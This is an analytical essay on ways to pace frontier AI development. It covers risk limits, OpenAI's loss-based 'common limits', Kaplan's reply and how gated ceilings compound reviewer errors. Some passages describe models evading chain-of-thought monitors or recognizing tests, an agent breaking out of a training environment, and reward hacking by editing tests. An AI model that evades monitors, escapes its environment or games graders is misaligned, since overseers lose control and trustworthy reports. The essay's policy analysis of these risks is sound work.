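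They call this their best guess at the ideal system because it would reward any measure that reduces danger, including ones regulators had not thought of. Companies might agree to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, since this would lower the risk each of them creates. Under a limit on training FLOP, the same choice would only make their models weaker. A company with a strong safety case could also move ahead, giving people more time with capable AI that can help with safety research.

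The example is less strict than it may sound. A company that stayed just below 1% a month would have a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, over a year and 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%, over five years. Five companies at the limit would together reach 45% in one year if their risks were independent. To keep one company's total risk below 1% over five years, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.017%.

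Nobody could check the estimates against experience in time. If the true risk were 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe would still be 89%. At a tenth of that risk, it would be 99%. A year without a catastrophe would therefore barely help anyone judge which assessor was right. Whether a company passes could also depend entirely on how the estimates are combined. If three assessors put the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 5%, the company passes on the median (0.8%) and fails on the average (2%).

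Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes their ideal system more vulnerable than simpler ones to an incompetent or malicious government. An official who wanted to punish one company or excuse another could choose assessors likely to give the desired result. Auditors would also need to detect when a company's AIs are doing AI research, one of the main sources of the risk. For these reasons, they would start with a temporary pause or with limits on computing or research models, and move to a risk limit only after more preparation.

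That preparation could include finding out which assessors deserve trust. Before a model's release, assessors could forecast less severe events, such as whether the model will, within three months, attack a system it has no permission to access, and a regulator could score their forecasts. A good record would be a reason to trust an assessor's forecasts about similar models, but a much weaker reason to trust forecasts about a model far more capable than any the assessor had been tested on.

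## OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence and the choice of yardstick

OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to agree on limits to capability and check them with a shared measurement. A limit on risk would instead depend on assessors, who may disagree widely. The company first raised the idea in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the leading developers could agree to hold growth in frontier capability to a certain rate per year. They didn't specify the rate or how to measure it, but they described an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to enforce limits. It could audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing and restrict how developers use the results.

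They also argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require something like a global surveillance regime. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman took a firmer position. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading company should be willing to promise the same.

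### A ceiling with two reasons to rise

The 2023 idea was a rate limit, whereas OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a moving ceiling on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A second principle would require companies to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

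OpenAI's proposal compares AI with people because alignment may not be enough. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than most ceilings that depend on safety evidence. For example, MIRI's suggested conditions for ending its halt concern whether people can align superintelligence and prevent its misuse, not how far it surpasses people.

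OpenAI would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. One common way to monitor a model is to have a second program check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to get better at recognizing tests. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers stay below a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

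Developing a new monitor does not prove that it works. To make this milestone a condition for raising the limit, companies would have to agree on a pass mark, for example that the monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions that testers plant in a model's work. A monitor that just met that standard would still miss about 10 of every 1,000 harmful actions, and a model that detected the test might withhold its more effective ways of evading the monitor.

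OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. The 2023 plan did include an enforcer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki has not given a start date either. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for now, because the principles restrict nobody until someone sets a number.

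OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. By its own account, an agent broke out of a training environment in September, and the company then stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, which cost it ground against competitors. If so, OpenAI has already accepted a temporary limit without waiting for its rivals, though it set the terms itself.

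### How pretraining loss works

The measurement that OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

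loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model has read "I" and gives the next three words these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
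|---|---|---|
| really | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The three logarithms add up to 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, but real text is never fully predictable.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. For instance, to predict the next line of a program well, a model has to work out what the program is for. He thinks prediction loss could serve as a shared benchmark regardless of how much AI contributes to the research, because it measures the result rather than the method.

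Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a cap on FLOP misses, and it has stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Another advantage is early warning. OpenAI researchers quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* describe a new model's loss as predictable, and a developer can watch it fall during training. An inspector could therefore ask for a forecast before the run and require the developer to stop at the limit, whereas most capability tests need a finished model.

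### What OpenAI's curve contains

With his essay, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on part of OpenAI's codebase. OpenAI's researchers have long preferred this test because they know the code is not public, so a model cannot have memorized it from the internet.

The table below converts some of the published losses into perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the last two rows come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

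| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. The lowest point on the curve belongs to an internal model beyond GPT-6.2.

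Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the internal model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken a developer 2.7 years at the old rate. The new rate cuts this to less than five months, which leaves little time to negotiate a first limit above Pachocki's range.

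The steeper line depends on the release dates of the few models released since February, so a delay between training and release would change the slope. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and points out that newer models train more on code. OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. But *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's study of open models, found that scores on code, web text and other data were strongly correlated. The acceleration is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help show how much of the fall came from better methods rather than more computing.

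### Choosing a number that means the same everywhere

Pachocki himself names four problems with using loss as a yardstick: it is hard to compare across companies, it is hard to connect to practical tests, it does not easily account for progress outside pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown.

Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. The second figure is past the range that Pachocki singles out, although the model is no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that this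 is easy to adjust. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by characters gives 0.20 for both models. Ivanov made a similar correction.

The companies would also have to use the same text, and none of them could have trained on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could create such a dataset fairly easily. The dataset would need to stay secret or keep changing. Ivanov used only text that appeared after the models' training data ended, and a regulator could do the same for each new generation of models.

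No one can tell from a model's loss alone what it can do. Pachocki writes that he does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them yet. The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is also unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. A regulator could still enforce any limit it chose, but would have little basis for deciding how far apart to set successive limits.

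### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's most capable internal system and, like OpenAI's, shows loss falling over time. Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data, which companies rarely share, and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan cautioned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

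Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit for this purpose.

First, loss does not measure what models learn after pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

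| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. If Anthropic's version of the index uses the same scale as Epoch's, whose trend is 16.6 points a year, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 16 months of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's own models show a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. An upper bound on capability matters more for a safety limit, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

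His second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that loss looks worse while the model stays just as useful. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Its loss is then infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. A moderate version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model gives 1% of the test's tokens a probability of one in a million instead of one half. Its average loss rises by 0.13, so a model that should score 0.70 scores 0.83.

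Auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to see whether its loss suddenly drops. They may find it harder to decide whether a company is cheating when it changes its training objective or adds data that happens to worsen the score. In the comments on his post, Davidmanheim argued that loss is still harder to game than most other measures. That may be true among honest companies, but a limit would give every company a new reason to want a bad score.

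Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning.

### Why a ceiling on loss favors reinforcement learning

Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing for pretraining and 40 for reinforcement learning, and its model's pretraining loss is exactly at the limit. If a better algorithm can reach that loss with 20 units, the company is not allowed to use the 40 units this frees to lower the loss further, but it can use them to double its reinforcement learning from 40 units to 80. Without the limit, it would probably have divided the freed units between the two stages.

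Reinforcement learning can be more dangerous because the model learns from whatever the grader rewards. In a programming task, a model rewarded for passing a set of tests may learn to cheat if it can edit them. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with graders) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Under a loss ceiling, companies would add more reinforcement learning while they waited to learn how to monitor the models they already had. This could make it harder to meet the condition for raising the limit.

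Ivanov's study estimates how capability depends on loss and release date, using 19 open models that reason before answering, released from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed loss, the models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 points a year at the open frontier. This suggests that a ceiling would have left about 52% of the usual pace of progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

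Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading closed models. It could also understate progress under a real ceiling, since these companies were free to improve pretraining and had less reason to concentrate on the later stages. But returns from reinforcement learning might shrink if the underlying model never improved, which nobody has tested at the frontier.

More seriously, Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build more capable AI without breaking the limit. Unused pretraining methods would also build up as an overhang, and a rival could steal them.

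They would still support the ceiling if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and would prefer that it include restrictions on new pretraining algorithms. They expect it to slow development somewhat, and companies could add other limits later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on research computing and considers limits on individual models a fundamentally bad way to control the pace of development. His objection is persuasive against a rule that covers only loss, but it is weaker if companies would accept this ceiling and reject the stricter cap on research computing.

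Pachocki did not propose loss alone, since his common limits would rest on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's counterproposal could supply those measurements. He would track three things besides loss:

- the capability of the finished model, for example on the Epoch index
- the model's ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

A combined rule could stop a company at whichever limit it reached first. With ceilings at a loss of 0.89 and a score of 145, the loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and the score limit would have blocked o3. A company would then gain less by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. The tests of evasion would also show whether monitoring still works on the model being tested, which is some of the evidence required for OpenAI's first threshold.

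The third measure is the closest to what Kaplan fears and the hardest to estimate. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with the method, so two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had passed a limit of two. Kaplan also suggests that outside auditors work inside the companies to verify the figures, including those for models that outsiders cannot use. He thinks these measures would fit well with Amodei's proposed waiting period.

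Kaplan's post supports one of Pachocki's reasons for looking beyond computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights would not have covered them. Kaplan still thinks computing may be the most important resource for AI research, so their low training FLOP is a better argument against judging single models by FLOP than against limiting a company's research computing.

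### What "relative to people" could mean

None of these measures compares AI with people. A person could try to guess the next token in OpenAI's code, but the score would not show how well that person does science or manages a company. Using loss as the yardstick would require translating "somewhat smarter than people" into a number such as 0.70, and nobody knows how to do that.

Capability tests allow a direct comparison, but AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so a limit would have to average many skills or apply to each one separately. An average could hide a large lead in hacking or persuasion behind weaker results elsewhere. Separate limits might block useful work in mathematics if AI surpassed people there first.

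Someone must also choose which people to compare the model with. A model may be better than any individual engineer but worse than a company of 5,000 engineers, who can divide the work and correct each other. Comparing the model with a company seems more relevant, because control of AI depends mostly on institutions, but it is much harder to test.

The hardest choice is whether to test people with or without AI. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Our principles* that AI will give people more capability, and that what they can do with it will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity. If that counts as growth in human ability, a limit on AI based on human ability will rise as AI improves.

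Suppose experts without AI score 100 on a test, and AI is allowed to score up to 20% more than people. Each time the ceiling rises, a company builds a model that reaches it, people start using the model, and someone tests those people again.

| Round | People's score if they match the AI they use | Ceiling | People's score if they gain half of the AI's lead over unaided experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
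| 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 144 | 110 | 132 |
| 3 | 144 | 173 | 116 | 139 |
| 4 | 173 | 207 | 120 | 144 |

In the first case, the ceiling passes twice the level of unaided experts in the fourth round and keeps rising forever. In the second, it levels off at 150. The first case is realistic for any test that grades only the final answer, since a person can copy what the AI produced. No one has shown in either case that the more capable models are safer.

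Testing people without AI would avoid this loop, but their abilities change so slowly that they would rarely raise the ceiling. A better test for keeping control might be how well people can check an AI's work. Researchers could plant faults in programs written by AI and count how many a team finds using its usual tools. A team that only copied answers would do badly. If those tools were AI models, the researchers would also need evidence that the models report faults honestly, so people's measured ability to check AI work could not grow much without new safety evidence.

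Altman's statement leaves unclear whether human ability and confidence in safety must both increase, or whether either is enough. OpenAI's second principle suggests that a company would need to demonstrate safeguards either way. But a reviewer might accept old safeguards because people had become more capable. Companies could prevent this by calculating two ceilings, one from the safety evidence and one from human ability, and obeying the lower. Better tools could then raise the human-ability ceiling, but companies could build nothing more capable until new evidence raised the safety ceiling.

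## What the combined designs keep from caps and rate limits, and what they lose

The seven cases differ in what they cap, what raises the cap, who decides and how anyone would notice a breach.

| Case | What it caps | What raises the cap | Who decides | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Chips that foreign operators install; earlier, the speed of exported computers | Quarterly dates; earlier, reviews | Commerce Department; earlier, the president | Purchase orders, which miss smuggled chips |
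| Company safety frameworks, as first written | Capability of a company's models | Safeguards that match the capability | The company | Its own tests, whistleblowers and some outside review |
| MIRI's draft treaty | FLOP per training run and size of unmonitored clusters | Agreement between the US and China, with no stated test | Executive Council, where each member has a veto | Inspectors, chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence |
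| AI 2040's Plan A | Capability of new models; total computing and robots | A safety case | US and China together | Monitors in data centers and published research |
| Waiting periods and compute shares | Age of the models that do AI research; share of computing for capabilities research | Passing days; growth of the company's total computing | Lawmakers, and an agency that could lengthen the wait | Audited logs of what chips are doing |
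| Amodei's proposed law | Models past capability thresholds | Matching progress in safety and security | A qualified agency | Outside tests and evaluators inside the company |
| OpenAI's common limits | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Better monitoring of AI, and growth in human ability | Nobody named yet | Not specified |

Only the Diffusion Rule's quarterly figures, the waiting period and the compute share would rise without anyone's approval. None of the cases requires both a fixed date and a safety test before a single ceiling can rise. Amodei's law would apply a schedule to the models that do research and a safety test to the models a company trains or releases. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that company frameworks similarly combine speed limits on development with a responsible third party's approval of any decision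 to improve capabilities rapidly.

### One leader and one follower under five rules

Suppose two developers would each quadruple the computing in their largest training run every year if nothing stopped them. The leader starts at 10^26 FLOP and the follower at 10^25. A government could apply one of five rules:

- Fixed cap: nobody may train above 10^26 FLOP.
- Rate limit: each developer may at most triple its own largest run in a year.
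- Scheduled ceiling: the limit starts at 10^26 FLOP and triples on each anniversary.
- Evidence-contingent ceiling: the limit starts at 10^26 FLOP and triples for everyone whenever reviewers accept the evidence for the next step. They accept it for the first two steps within weeks, but for the third only at the end of the fourth year.
- Date and evidence: the limit triples at most once a year, on the anniversary, and only if reviewers have accepted the evidence for that step. The evidence arrives at the same times as before.

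The table gives each developer's largest run in units of 10^26 FLOP, just after any increase on that anniversary.

| Rule | Leader, year 1 | Leader, year 2 | Leader, year 3 | Leader, year 4 | Follower, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 25.6 |
| Fixed cap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate limit | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 8.1 |
| Scheduled ceiling | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 25.6 |
| Evidence-contingent ceiling | 4 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 25.6 |
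| Date and evidence | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 25.6 |

The fixed cap stops the leader at once and the follower after 20 months. By year 4 it holds the leader to 1/256 of the computing it would otherwise have used, and the follower to about 1/26. The rate limit restricts both from the start. It leaves each with about a third of the computing it would otherwise have used and preserves the leader's tenfold advantage.

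The scheduled ceiling restricts the leader as much as the rate limit does but never affects the follower, so the leader's advantage shrinks to about threefold. The evidence-contingent ceiling doesn't restrict the leader for most of the first 19 months, then stops it for 29 months. By the time reviewers accept the third step, the follower has nearly caught up.

Adding dates to the evidence requirement makes little difference here, because the third gate causes most of the delay. The dates would have mattered much more if reviewers had accepted all four steps in the first weeks. The evidence-contingent ceiling would then have let the leader grow at full speed for more than three years, while the combined rule would have held it to the schedule.

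The numbers in a rule can matter more than its type. After four years under the scheduled ceiling, which triples every year, the leader is only about 10 months behind where it would have been. If the ceiling doubled every year instead, the leader would be two years behind, still short of the many years that Lifland thinks are needed.

### What a moving ceiling keeps

Under any of the three moving ceilings, an inspector can compare a training run with one published number, which is the same for both developers. Lifland and colleagues point out that this also makes corruption easier to catch. An official could take a bribe to ignore a company that exceeds its compute limit, but the breach would be fairly clear. If an official bribed a risk assessor, nobody could prove that the assessor's judgment was biased. Compliance with an evidence-contingent ceiling is therefore easy to check on any given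 day, but the decision to raise the ceiling is harder to check because it depends on risk assessors' judgment.

A ceiling with dates also has a maximum pace that is known in advance. In the example, no legal run can exceed 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP in year 4. Under the combined rule, safety evidence can slow the pace but not speed it up. If the ceiling depended on evidence alone, with no dates, its maximum pace would not be known in advance.

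Lawmakers and security teams could use this assurance to plan. Anton Leicht (2026) notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that lawmaking becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models, and that regular reports may miss a great deal if much can go wrong within a quarter.

But the maximum pace applies only to what the rule counts. Ho's best guess is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, tripling the FLOP ceiling annually would let effective compute grow 30-fold a year. To hold that growth to threefold, the government would have to cut the ceiling by 70% a year, so a schedule meant to let capability rise slowly might need a falling FLOP ceiling. For this reason, Carlsmith suggests designing an international agreement so that its computing limits tighten over time.

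### Dates, jumps and pressure on the line

A rule-maker has to choose a schedule's dates before knowing when the most dangerous period will come. AI Futures Project members' median estimates for when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive slowing would be good starting roughly when that happens. A schedule with its slowest stretch in 2028 could therefore be a year late or two years early.

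They also argue that extra time is more useful near the end of the process, because the risk of going too fast is higher and the available AIs can do more of the safety work. Under a ceiling that triples every year, the first step lasts as long as the fourth. The rule-maker could make later steps longer, but would have to guess the level of computing at which extra time is most useful.

Waiting for evidence of danger before setting any limit is risky, because by the time experts agree that AI has reached a critical milestone, companies may have passed a worse one, or a new government may have lost interest. Lifland and colleagues therefore see value in starting moderate limits early, so that regulators get some practice.

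Scheduled steps also create jumps. Under the yearly schedule, the leader can triple its training compute overnight, and it will probably have the chips ready because it bought them while it waited. The Diffusion Rule's cap rose every quarter, by 50% at first and 19% at the end. Monthly steps of about 10% would produce the same threefold growth in a year with much smaller jumps. They would add almost no work if the ceiling rose only by date, but a gate at every step would require 12 reviews a year.

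Competitors and customers create pressure to change a limit, as do the companies under it. The US government raised its computer export limits largely because it believed computers on the market already exceeded them. Lifland and colleagues propose a limit on risk with some of these changes built into the rule. The government could start with the level of risk the United States could achieve alone, tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, and relax it if China sped up.

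A gate could work as designed and still permit far more danger than the word "safety" suggests, as an illustration from Lifland and colleagues shows. They suppose that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. Their example limit of 1% a month comes from the 40% figure, which three companies would reach in about 17 months if each ran an independent risk of 1% a month. By comparison, they note, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

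A published date could add to the pressure on reviewers. Once it has passed, a company can call any further review a broken promise, and it may have idle chips and worried investors to point to. To resist this pressure, the law would have to define the date as the earliest on which the ceiling may rise and state that no company is entitled to an increase.

### A gate that never opens

In the worked example, reviewers eventually accept the third step, but nothing in the rule guarantees this. Carlsmith criticizes proposals that would lift a halt only after something like a formal proof or an extremely broad consensus. People keep dying while they wait for the benefits of safe AI, and civilization still faces other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

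He gives rough figures for the harms of delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one mainly counts the lives of people alive now or humanity's long-term survival. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for at least a few years.

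This reasoning suggests a different kind of gate, which would open once further waiting no longer reduces the risk enough. Suppose the next step carries a 20% risk of disaster, which falls by 3 percentage points a year for three years and then by only 0.05 points a year. A gate that requires a risk of 1% would stay closed for about 200 more years after that. A gate based on Carlsmith's comparison would open after the first three years, with the risk still at 11%. He accepts that it may sometimes be right to end a halt while significant risk remains, but the public would be very hard to persuade. A company would also have an interest in claiming that safety research had stalled.

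A long halt can also fail before the conditions for lifting it are met. Carlsmith calculates that a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing could match a paused leader in a little over two years, using a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the first project would need one year and the second two. Progress might be slower during a pause, since fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have less computing for experiments.

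For a national rule, the available time may be even shorter. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the leader's 29-month halt in the example would outlast the American lead. Carlsmith would let the standard at each gate depend partly on how quickly unapproved projects are catching up. This would prevent a halt from continuing after it had stopped protecting anyone, but it would again let rivals influence when the ceiling rises.

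### How mistakes add up over several gates

Suppose a developer reaches five gates over several years and first submits an unsafe model at each one, and that reviewers wrongly pass such a model 10% of the time. When they catch the problem, the developer fixes it and later moves on to the next gate. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, they have a 59% chance (0.9^5) of catching all five unsafe models and a 41% chance of passing at least one.

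Repeated attempts at one gate have a similar effect. If reviewers wrongly pass an unsafe model 5% of the time and the developer may try ten times, its chance of getting through is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. To keep the total chance of a mistake below 5% over five gates, reviewers would need an error rate of about 1% with one attempt per gate and about 0.1% with ten.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all the mistakes came from one blind spot, such as a test that every model recognizes, the chance of any mistake over five gates could be as low as 10%, but then all five gates would fail together. With repeated attempts, the true figure could be lower than 40%, because an unchanged model might fail the same test again. It could also be higher, because a developer that adjusts its model after every failure learns what the test can detect and may end up with a model that passes without being safer.

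Banning second attempts would be too harsh, because reviewers also reject safe models. If they wrongly reject 20% of safe models at each gate, a developer whose models are all safe has only a 33% chance of passing five gates on the first attempt. Allowing two attempts at each gate raises this to 82%. But if a gate wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models, allowing a second attempt raises that rate to just under 10%.

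Fixed review dates can help by limiting how often a developer may try to pass. Over four years, an unsafe model has a 19% chance of wrongly passing at least once if reviews are annual (four attempts), and a 91% chance if they are monthly (48 attempts). This advantage of combining a schedule with safety reviews does not depend on anyone choosing the right pace for raising the ceiling. However, with annual reviews, a developer whose safe model is mistakenly rejected may have to wait a year to try again.

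Smaller steps involve a similar tradeoff. Splitting a yearly threefold increase into 12 monthly gates gives reviewers more chances to be wrong, but each mistake allows a run only about 10% larger than the last approved one. Reviewers may also find at the next gate what they missed at the previous one, though they can correct the mistake only if they have the power to lower the ceiling again.

### Rise by default or hold by default

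A rule that uses both dates and evidence needs a default for when the date arrives and the evidence is unclear. If the ceiling rises by default, the regulator or another critic has to prove that the next step is dangerous, whereas if the ceiling holds, the developer has to prove that the step is safe.

Suppose that on each scheduled date, the evidence clearly supports safety 30% of the time, clearly shows danger 20% of the time, and is unclear the other 50%. A ceiling that rises by default then goes up 80% of the time, and one that holds by default goes up 30% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that five increases in a row happen on schedule is 33% under the first rule and about 0.2% under the second. Two laws with the same dates, tests and reviewers could therefore produce very different rates of progress if their defaults differ.

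The computer export limits came close to rising by default, and Amodei's waiting period would end unless an agency extended it. OpenAI's common limits, as Kaplan describes them, would stay in place by default.

Carlsmith thinks the burden within a country should fall on developers. Companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, he thinks, and it should be illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear standards. This seems right for steps that could cause an irreversible disaster such as extinction, since a mistaken delay can usually be corrected.

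The default also affects which evidence people look for. If an increase goes ahead unless someone proves it dangerous, a company gains by running fewer difficult tests. Requiring proof of safety forces the company to test, but it then gains by choosing tests it expects to pass. A regulator can deal with that by choosing the tests itself. Too little testing is harder to fix, because nobody knows which dangers a company has failed to look for.

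Holding by default is harder between rival countries, which may not trust any reviewer with their secrets. They could share the secrets openly, but then the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms instead of keeping it frozen. A limit that rises on schedule by default requires no such disclosure when neither country objects. However, a country that wanted to object would need access to the other's models to find evidence of danger, so disclosure would again be a problem when the evidence mattered most.

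As capability grows, a law could switch from raising the limit on schedule unless reviewers find a problem to raising it only with their approval. Alternatively, it could let an agency delay any increase for, say, 90 days without proof of a problem, and require stronger evidence for each extension. This would give reviewers time to investigate a warning sign, but the burden of proof would return to them after 90 days. The delay is therefore better suited to a suspected fault that tests can confirm than to a general inability to tell whether a very capable model is trustworthy.

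### Leicht's sequence

Leicht would use three kinds of limits in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing, that companies put into AI development. Safety gates set standards that companies must meet before developing AI further. Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress at a time. He thinks sustainable pacing requires all three, but he considers most pacing methods almost unworkable today because of practical constraints.

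Leicht explains that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, has suggested that Meta might move more of its computing from research to serving users. But Leicht thinks companies could game these limits fairly easily.

A careful definition could remove some of the opportunities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one for rules that restrict the computing a company uses to make AI more capable. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they exclude some work so that companies can use the remaining computing to improve safety and serve the public. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, which is another way of putting the burden of proof on the developer. They pay little attention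 to activities that need little computing.

Safety gates require judgments about whether an AI is safe, which input limits avoid. Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors to find their AIs safe, and worry that a poorly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. A speed limit on capability needs less judgment about safety but a much better way to measure progress. One practical benefit, according to Leicht, is that an enforced speed limit would in effect ban the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement without banning all use of AI in research.

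Westover, like Lifland and colleagues, would begin with simple limits and turn to risk assessment later. Overlapping the limits seems safer than replacing one with the next. Regulators could keep an input limit in force while they test a gate on models with deliberately planted faults. If the gate caught all of the first 20 unsafe models, they could be 95% confident only that its miss rate was below about 14%. To show that the rate was below 1%, they would need about 300 trials without a miss, and the planted faults would have to resemble real ones. The input limit might therefore have to last much longer than its designers hoped.

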